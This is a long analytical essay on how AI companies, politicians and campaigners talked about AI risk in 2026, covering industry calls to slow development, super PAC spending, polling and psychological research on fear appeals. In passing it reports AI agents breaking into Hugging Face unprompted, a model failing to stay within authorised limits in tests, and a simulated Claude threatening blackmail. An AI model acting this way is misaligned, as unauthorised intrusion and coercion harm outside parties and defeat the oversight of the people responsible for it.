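Altman's tone changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

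On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

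The employees asked for the ability to slow down, which was less than the immediate stop that signatories of the 2023 pause letter had wanted. But executives of the major companies had not signed that letter.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The news agency ANI listed three steps in the essay: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination on pace across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own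 Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

People often ask why executives who fear AI keep building it. One answer is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down.

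A government can change this by fining any company that races. With a fine of 2, racing while the other company slows down brings 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Racing while the other company also races brings minus 1, less than the 0 from slowing down. A sincere executive might therefore keep racing while asking for a fine, though an insincere one could ask for the same thing.

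The fine works only if it covers every competitor, and an American fine would not bind a Chinese company. President Trump has relied on this objection. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, he dismissed talk of AI escaping control as a sick conspiracy and argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that in October he was still answering questions about limits on AI by saying that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. He was rejecting a call to slow down from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had helped to spread his argument by warning about losing the lead.

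The public partly agrees with him. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from 16 to 18 September, most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, though they also wanted development to slow down. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September asked 1,277 adults which was more important, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of other countries. Seventy-three per cent chose safety and responsibility and 23 per cent chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many people apparently want a lead over China but would put safety first if they could not have both.

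### Are the warnings marketing?

Altman's remark about Mythos echoed an accusation that critics had made against OpenAI itself since 2023. The full argument has several steps:

1. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors put money into technology that they believe to be extraordinarily powerful.
3. Governments that believe it too will favour the leading companies, either with rules that smaller rivals can't afford or with help against China.
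4. The companies therefore profit from their warnings.
5. So they don't mean them.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued for most of these steps in 2025. It said that the promise of AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors, and that talk of existential risk often helps that pitch too. In its view, such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, encourages people to adopt them and supports the idea of an arms race with China. It also narrows the debate to how fast AI should advance, leaving little room for other questions about how companies build and use it. AI Now mainly objects to these effects, so its criticism would apply even if every executive sincerely feared AI.

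AI Now had some support for its view that AI's power was exaggerated. In a survey it cited from early 2025, 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, however, AI agents have broken into an outside company without anyone telling them to, so at least the warnings about cyberattacks described a real ability.

Whether warnings bring in money is less clear. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for it, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, even though he has reason to welcome anything that attracts investment to the industry. In March, 57 per cent of respondents told NBC that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. AI companies need more users and permission to build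 data centres, as IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points out, so public fear harms them. Investors and voters may react in opposite ways, so the same warning could help a company raise money and also lose it a local planning vote.

The claim about rules is plausible because the cost of complying often doesn't depend much on a company's size. If a safety audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Yet OpenAI's president has helped to pay for a political group that fights strict rules, which he would have little reason to do if large companies saw regulation mainly as protection from competitors.

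The last step is the weakest, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A plumber who sells copper pipes gains if he convinces the town that its lead pipes are dangerous, but lead is still poisonous, and the council can test the water to find out how bad the problem is. The plumber may also believe everything he says. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay, which reads like an assessment of threats, "also reads as a positioning statement", and it may well have been both.

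Scientists with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. On 13 July 2026, a week before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, Nobel laureates and technology executives released a statement about the economic consequences of advanced AI. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the statement called on governments and businesses to act immediately, because the coming change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster. Many of the people behind the statement do not work for AI companies, so a wish to sell AI can't explain their warning, though they could still be wrong, and many other experts expect much slower change.

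Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an executive is sincere. Eight in ten sincere executives would warn the public, but so would six in ten insincere ones, because warnings are good for business. Hearing a warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to 57 per cent. If the executive also shelves a finished product, which three in ten sincere executives would do but only one in ten insincere ones, the estimate should rise to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a warning that requires no sacrifice should hardly change anyone's mind.

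OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

A company whose agents have just attacked another company has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever its executives think about human extinction. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the loss of control over its present systems seriously, but weaker evidence about whether its leaders believe a future system could kill everyone.

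### Super PACs that avoid the subject

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry has two rival networks of them. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Brockman was therefore a major funder of a campaign for lighter rules while OpenAI's chief executive was endorsing a slower pace.

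The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It is not the London research firm of the same name that polls for Politico. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported for the left-leaning news site The Intercept that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of that money went towards elections.

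Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future tried to defeat him, while Public First backed him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two networks had spent more than $50 million on candidates in nearly 50 races, but that their television and online advertisements largely avoided AI. This makes sense for a group whose aim is to elect friendly politicians, because an advertisement about crime or prices may win an ally more votes than one about AI, and the ally can still vote as the group wants on AI in Congress. But it meant that the groups with perhaps the strongest interest in AI policy added little to public discussion of it.

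After the primaries, the super PACs became more cautious. In the count Sledge published five days before the election, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. One of them, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". This explanation comes from observers, not from the super PACs. Another possible reason for spending on safe seats is that a donor can be almost certain of having helped a future member of Congress.

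Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive race. They backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

| Spending in the 2026 elections | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
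| AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Public First, for Bores | about $15 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | more than $8.1 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future, general election | about $10 million | Stan |
| Groups linked to Leading the Future, for Graham | $4.8 million | Stan |
| Advertisements about "tech accountability" and AI, 136 races | about $60 million (partisan estimate) | Tech Oversight |
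| Elon Musk, all political donations | more than $400 million | Curi |

Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the Bores race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's two figures. Musk owns an AI company, but his donations helped Republicans generally, so the $400 million is not a measure of spending on AI policy.

Opponents of the industry did talk about AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, ran attacks in four states on politicians of both parties over their positions on AI, and a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans in four states. The widest count is in *The AI Election* (2026), a partisan report by the advocacy group Tech Oversight that calls a Democratic win "our victory". It found 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns with advertisements about what it calls tech accountability, and cited estimates that such advertising cost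 a total of $60 million.

That figure overstates how much voters heard about AI. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so a commercial that blamed a data centre for high electricity bills counted in full. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. But the group could not search streaming television and probably missed some advertisements. The advertisements it found focused on immediate harms and the power of technology companies, and contained very little about transformative AI. One exception was Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who called for a ban on superintelligence but also tied AI to jobs and affordability.

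### Believing the warning, doubting the company

In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 per cent said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, and 68 per cent said they wanted to make tasks easier. Respondents answered yes or no to each aim, so at least 49 per cent must have said yes to both power and scientific and medical advances. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) called power and replacing workers the "top motives", although CBS News had not asked respondents to rank them.

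Most Democrats and most Republicans distrusted the companies. Eighty-three per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans told CBS that the companies wanted more power for themselves. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Later that month, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac University that they supported independent safety standards for the companies.

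Yet many people who distrust the companies seem to believe their warnings. In Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity genuinely believed it, and 26 per cent called the warnings marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). People can believe a company's warning and trust the company less because it keeps building the technology it warns about.

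Psychologists have studied how people respond to messages from sources they distrust, though not with warnings about AI. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on nuclear submarines, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, opinions at first shifted towards the article's position in a net 23 per cent of cases when the source was trusted, compared with about 7 per cent when it was distrusted. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source. Later research found that this delayed effect occurs only under certain conditions. Still, some people who dismissed an executive's warning in September may have remembered the danger by November and forgotten who described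 it.

People also listen to a distrusted source who seems to speak against his own interests. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for tougher courts but not when he argued for more lenient ones. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown may benefit in the same way, but only if the audience thinks a slowdown would hurt him. Someone who sees the warning as marketing thinks it helps him, and so has no reason to credit him with honesty.

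Distrust of AI companies can strengthen a warning's case for regulation. IPS Journal argues that high distrust leads people to demand stricter regulation, as banks found after the 2008 financial crisis. A person who thinks that AI is dangerous and that its makers want power has two reasons to want outside control. But people also doubt the government. In CBS's May poll, two-thirds thought government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough or at all.

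The companies' warnings do not seem to have made many more Americans believe that AI threatens humanity. In that October poll, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Over a similar period, AI rose quickly on the public's list of priorities. If the warnings contributed to that rise, it was probably by making a fear most voters already had seem more urgent.

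## Alarming messages and what they do

AI companies' warnings in 2026 do not seem to have changed what most Americans believe about AI. Alarming messages have had clearer effects in experiments. People who heard or read that AI could be catastrophic became more pessimistic about it immediately afterwards, although specialists hardly changed their views. Health research also shows that frightening messages change people's intentions modestly, and more when people learn that something would help. But nobody seems to have tested whether an alarming message about AI still affects what people say or do weeks later.

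### The case for alarm

The argument for alarming communication needs at least four premises:

1. Transformative AI could do enormous harm.
2. People underrate this danger.
3. Frightened people are more likely to act.
4. What they do will reduce the danger.

Experts disagree so much that critics of alarming messages can dispute that the danger is real. The experts' median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is fast. Supporters of alarm can accept even these figures and still defend their position, because a town would replace its water pipes if there were a much smaller chance of mass poisoning.

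Whether people underrate the danger of AI depends on which danger is meant. Compared with experts, the public expects slower progress and thinks smaller AI disasters are less likely. But in mid-2026, more than a quarter of American voters said extinction from AI was likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't imagine the worst. They may instead underrate how soon AI could transform society, or how much their own attention to it matters.

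Fear may also make people turn away instead of acting, and this is the objection that psychologists have studied most.

Even if frightened people act, they may not make anyone safer. They could demand hasty rules, or a government that hears how powerful AI will be may want to build it before its rivals do. MIRI tries to avoid these outcomes by asking for something specific, an international treaty, but the treaty would need China's agreement, which American voters can't provide.

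The argument also lacks a comparison with calmer messages. Even if all four premises are true, a calmer message that people trust for longer might do more good.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay, and the students who heard the most frightening version followed the advice least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the two psychologists described several defensive reactions: people avoid thinking about the subject, turn against the speaker, or forget and play down what they heard.

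In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear sometimes works and sometimes leads to such reactions. It is one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about alcohol.

In Witte's model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems large, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could take it (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she tries to deal with the danger, which Witte called danger control. Otherwise she tries to get rid of the fear, perhaps by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. Witte called this fear control.

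Four invented messages show what the model predicts:

| | Action seems likely to help | Nothing seems likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Large threat** | "AI could escape human control within ten years. Your senator is undecided on the safety bill. Here is her number." The reader phones. | "AI could escape human control within ten years, and nobody can stop the companies." The reader calls it hype and closes the page. |
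| **Small threat** | "Chatbots sometimes get opening hours wrong. Your senator is undecided on the safety bill. Here is her number." The reader agrees but doesn't phone. | "Chatbots sometimes get opening hours wrong, and there is little anyone can do." The reader has forgotten it by lunch. |

The model implies that a campaigner can do harm by making a message more frightening. Suppose a reader rates the threat at 6 out of 10 and her ability to deal with it at 7. Because her ability rating is higher, she responds to the message by making a phone call. A stronger version raises her threat rating to 9 but tells her nothing new about what she can do. The threat rating is now higher, so she closes the page.

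Fear control is also hard to tell from indifference. Someone who has calmed himself by deciding that AI is hype may sincerely tell a pollster that it doesn't worry him.

### What the health research found

Health organisations disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers have tried to settle the matter with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Meta-analyses usually express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than about 62 per cent of those who didn't.

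*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, with effect sizes of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. As the model predicts, strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when combined with high efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can act effectively against the threat, and produced the most defensiveness when efficacy was low.

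*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but on average they also worked without one. The study found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and no sign that very frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones.

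This counts against the strongest version of Witte's model, in which too much fear leaves people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing. It fits a weaker version, in which frightening messages persuade less when people don't believe they can act effectively. Some people may still react defensively even if average willingness to act rises.

Single experiments sometimes do show a reversal. In one by Smalec and Klingle, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, frightening messages about bulimia had an effect of 1.40 when they described getting help as easy and minus 0.60 when they described it as difficult. But each comparison involved only 22 people, and results from such small groups vary a lot by chance.

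Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to argue that warnings of extinction lead people to dismiss the message. Eighty-nine of the 248 studies used messages that mentioned death, and the theory's predictions about when mentioning death would help or hurt all failed.

A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two parts of efficacy. It combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages worked better when they stated that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were able to take it made no detectable difference, although few experiments had tested this separately.

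| Fear appeals compared with weaker or no fear appeals | Comparisons | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 158 | 0.31 |
| With a statement that the action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| With no statement on whether the action works | 60 | 0.18 |
| About cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| About smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| About driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| About the environment or society | 11 | 0.06 |

People do not always do what they intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Fear also made people more willing to pass the message on, which matters for a subject that people seldom discuss. But only one of the 54 studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version of the message made no difference. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver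 Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013), a meta-analysis of 13 experiments, found that messages about road accidents frightened people a great deal but had no reliable effect on measures of their driving.

### A danger nobody can remove alone

Most of these messages concerned dangers that people can largely remove for themselves. A tetanus vaccination, for example, protects the person who gets it even if nobody else is vaccinated. Someone who phones their senator about AI has high self-efficacy, because anyone can make a phone call, but low response efficacy, because the call barely reduces the danger. In Bigsby and Albarracín's results, it was response efficacy that made a difference.

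The closest match to AI in the data is messages about the environment or society, where one person's action also changes little. Across eleven comparisons, these had an effect of 0.06, which means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 52 per cent of those who did not, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Eleven comparisons are too few to predict how well frightening messages about AI will work, but they suggest that a campaigner who expects the average effect found in health research will be disappointed.

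Campaigners can try to show that collective action works. MIRI's pledge to march only if 100,000 others pledge does this, because nobody who signs it risks marching alone. Opponents of data centres have an easier task, since residents can see when they win a planning vote. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear works better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits such as exercise. If this also holds for AI, alarm should be better at producing signatures than at sustaining years of political work.

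### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes how the audience responded. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

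About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate among those 89 rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median's rise from 50 to 70 per cent looks larger than it was because respondents chose from seven ranges. Fifty and 70 are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

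| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, but respondents reported their familiarity only after the event, so those surprised by the talk may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand. The 20 per cent of experts who moved down were only two people.

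People who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with this title are not typical. Before the talk, Soares's audience put the risk at 50 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Ninety-three per cent of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in July 2023. The same talk might have had a larger effect on a less interested audience, because they would have heard less of the argument before, or a smaller effect, because they would not have come to be persuaded.

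The missing control group is a more serious weakness. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly wanted a high number, and some may have given one to please him. Others may have changed their answers only because they had more time to think. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the 89 who remained were the more receptive ones.

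An organiser could deal with much of this by inviting twice as many people as the hall holds, admitting a random half, and sending everyone the questions a month later. The answers from those who weren't admitted would show what the audience would have thought without the talk.

### Readers of doomsday and readers with expertise

A better-controlled test comes from an experiment on another subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found that it hardly does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an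 executive.

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 815 Americans online, none with a background in computing, and randomly assigned them to packets. Among people who read the doomsday packet, opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, but the other packets, which gave neutral explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems, can serve as a rough control. People who read those became slightly more positive, by 0.05 to 0.13 points, so the doomsday packet probably made a difference of about half a point.

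The doomsday packet may have increased fear of losing control of AI, even though its readers agreed with statements about loss of control slightly less after reading (a fall of 0.14 points). Agreement fell more among readers of the neutral packets, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The second survey used different statements, which were harder to accept. Statements in the first survey included the claim that AI can influence opinions, while those in the second included the claim that humans might become unable to turn it off. The researchers rightly called their before-and-after result inconclusive.

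Experts seem harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of why AI may pursue the wrong goals
- a warning about new technologies by the software engineer Bill Joy
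- a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field found a slight trend towards more concern but no significant effect. People reacted to the vivid scenario much as they did to the magazine article, and they rated Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected to the reasoning in the texts, for example that it naively extended a trend on a graph.

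Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.85, nearly three times the average for fear appeals. The survey therefore shows that the texts did not greatly change experts' opinions, but it could have missed an effect of ordinary size.

None of these studies measured whether people talked about AI afterwards or did anything about it. A reader can come away thinking that AI is more dangerous and still not want to act. That would explain why messages about extinction were the least motivating in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

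### Despair

People who think disaster is certain have no reason to try to prevent it. A high estimate of the risk leads to fatalism only if people also think nothing can lower it. A campaign that could lower the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent is worth joining, but if the chance will stay at 99 per cent whatever anyone does, a mother may reasonably spend the evening with her children instead.

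The doomsday packet made readers more negative about AI and lowered their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points, while confidence rose among readers of the neutral packets. Testing is one of the main remedies on offer, so the doomsday packet may have given readers more to fear while reducing their faith in something that might help. Witte's model predicts that some of them would then avoid the subject, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

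The Harvard audience showed no sign of giving up. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that they would act on it.

Research on climate change offers better evidence. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56 per cent agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey can't show whether alarming messages caused this belief, or whether the belief stopped anyone from acting. An experiment with about 59,000 people in 63 countries, published in 2024, compared eleven ways of communicating about the climate. A text meant to arouse negative emotions increased sharing of information on social media the most. But none of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If AI is similar,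 alarming messages could get people to talk about it more without getting them to do much else.

Despair doesn't always stop people from acting. Three years after announcing a "death with dignity" strategy, Yudkowsky published a book that called for a treaty, though he is not a typical case.

### When the danger does not arrive

People may stop listening to warnings if too many are false alarms. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this because forecasters issue many and records show which were right. In the United States, about three in four are false alarms.

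The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, after allowing for differences such as storm strength. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

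But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought more of the warnings were false were slightly more likely to take shelter. Both survey teams also found that people had little idea of their own county's rate. False alarms may lead to deaths, but the evidence is mixed, and it is unclear how a rate that people don't know would change what they do.

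A high rate of false alarms can also be sensible. Acting on a warning is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of the danger, is greater than the burden of acting. If being caught by a tornado is 1,000 times as bad as spending half an hour in the cellar, people should go down whenever the chance is above 0.1 per cent, even though nearly all of those trips will turn out to have been unnecessary. Halting AI development would be a greater sacrifice than requiring safety tests, so campaigners need a higher probability or a larger loss to justify it.

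People can tell within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning that AI may some day escape control has no end date, so nothing can prove it false. Dates make a forecast easier to check but also easier to ridicule. In January 2028, some people will remember the title of *AI 2027* but not the later note about its authors' median forecasts.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release.

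A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If a town replaces its lead pipes before any child falls ill, some residents may conclude that the work was unnecessary.

So far, Americans don't seem to have tired of warnings about AI. In May 2023, about six in ten thought AI could threaten humanity's future, and about as many did in August 2025, after more than two years of warnings and no catastrophe. The questions differed, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

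### Accurate alarm and emotional wording

An alarming message is accurate if it leads people to think the danger is as great as the evidence suggests, and exaggerated if it leads them to think the danger is greater. Suppose inspectors find too much lead in the water of 40 of a town's 2,000 homes. "Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and 40 homes here have too much of it" is frightening and accurate. "Our children are drinking poison" is exaggerated, because a parent who hears it will think her own water is probably affected, when the chance is 2 per cent. Calm wording can also mislead. "Your water is almost certainly fine" is true for each household, but it may stop the parents in those 40 homes from having their water tested.

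Sincere people can exaggerate without knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their book literally, but someone who accepts the experts' 2 or 10 per cent will find it greatly exaggerated. The Harvard audience's median estimate moved further from the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in 2023 and closer to Soares's opinion. A survey of the audience can't show whether the evening informed or misled people, because that depends on who is right about AI.

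There is a good argument for emotional wording. Fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, and a patient who hears "this could kill you" may understand her situation better than one who hears a survival rate in a flat voice. A frightened campaigner also hides something relevant if he speaks without emotion.

The main argument against alarming messages is that they work just as well for false claims. In a 2017 essay, Scott Alexander called rhetoric in general a symmetric weapon, one that is as useful to people who are wrong as to people who are right. In one of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer tested frightening messages about drugs in 1974. Messages about marijuana had no noticeable effect, but a message about a drug that did not exist had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the whole collection. The audience knew nothing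 about the invented drug, so they had no reason to doubt what they read. Most people know little about transformative AI, so they are in a similar position.

An honest speaker can still use emotional wording if he also gives people what they need to judge the claim, including how likely he thinks the danger is and who disagrees. He might say, "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills my children. Many people who know the subject think I'm wrong, and I'm frightened." This may persuade fewer people than a flat prediction of doom, but if his children are alive in 2050, his listeners will have less reason to ignore the next warning.

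## Extinction or everyday harm: which risks to talk about

Messages about AI can focus on extinction and loss of control, or on immediate harms such as lost jobs, fraud and damage to children. In tests from 2024 and 2025, Americans thought immediate harms were more likely, and said that messages about jobs and children would do the most to make them act. Three experiments found no consistent evidence for critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. It is less clear whether campaigners should lead with everyday harms, because the rules they win that way may do little to prevent extinction or loss of control. Most of these tests also predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which may have made a catastrophe easier to believe in.

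The choice of subject is separate from how frightening the wording is. "A chatbot encouraged a lonely boy to end his life" is about an everyday harm and would frighten most parents. "Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at a few per cent" is about a far greater harm, but it would frighten few people.

### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, soon after the heads of several AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering. Like the AI Now Institute two years later, they thought such stories served technology companies, partly by weakening the arguments for regulation. Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention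 away from immediate harms.

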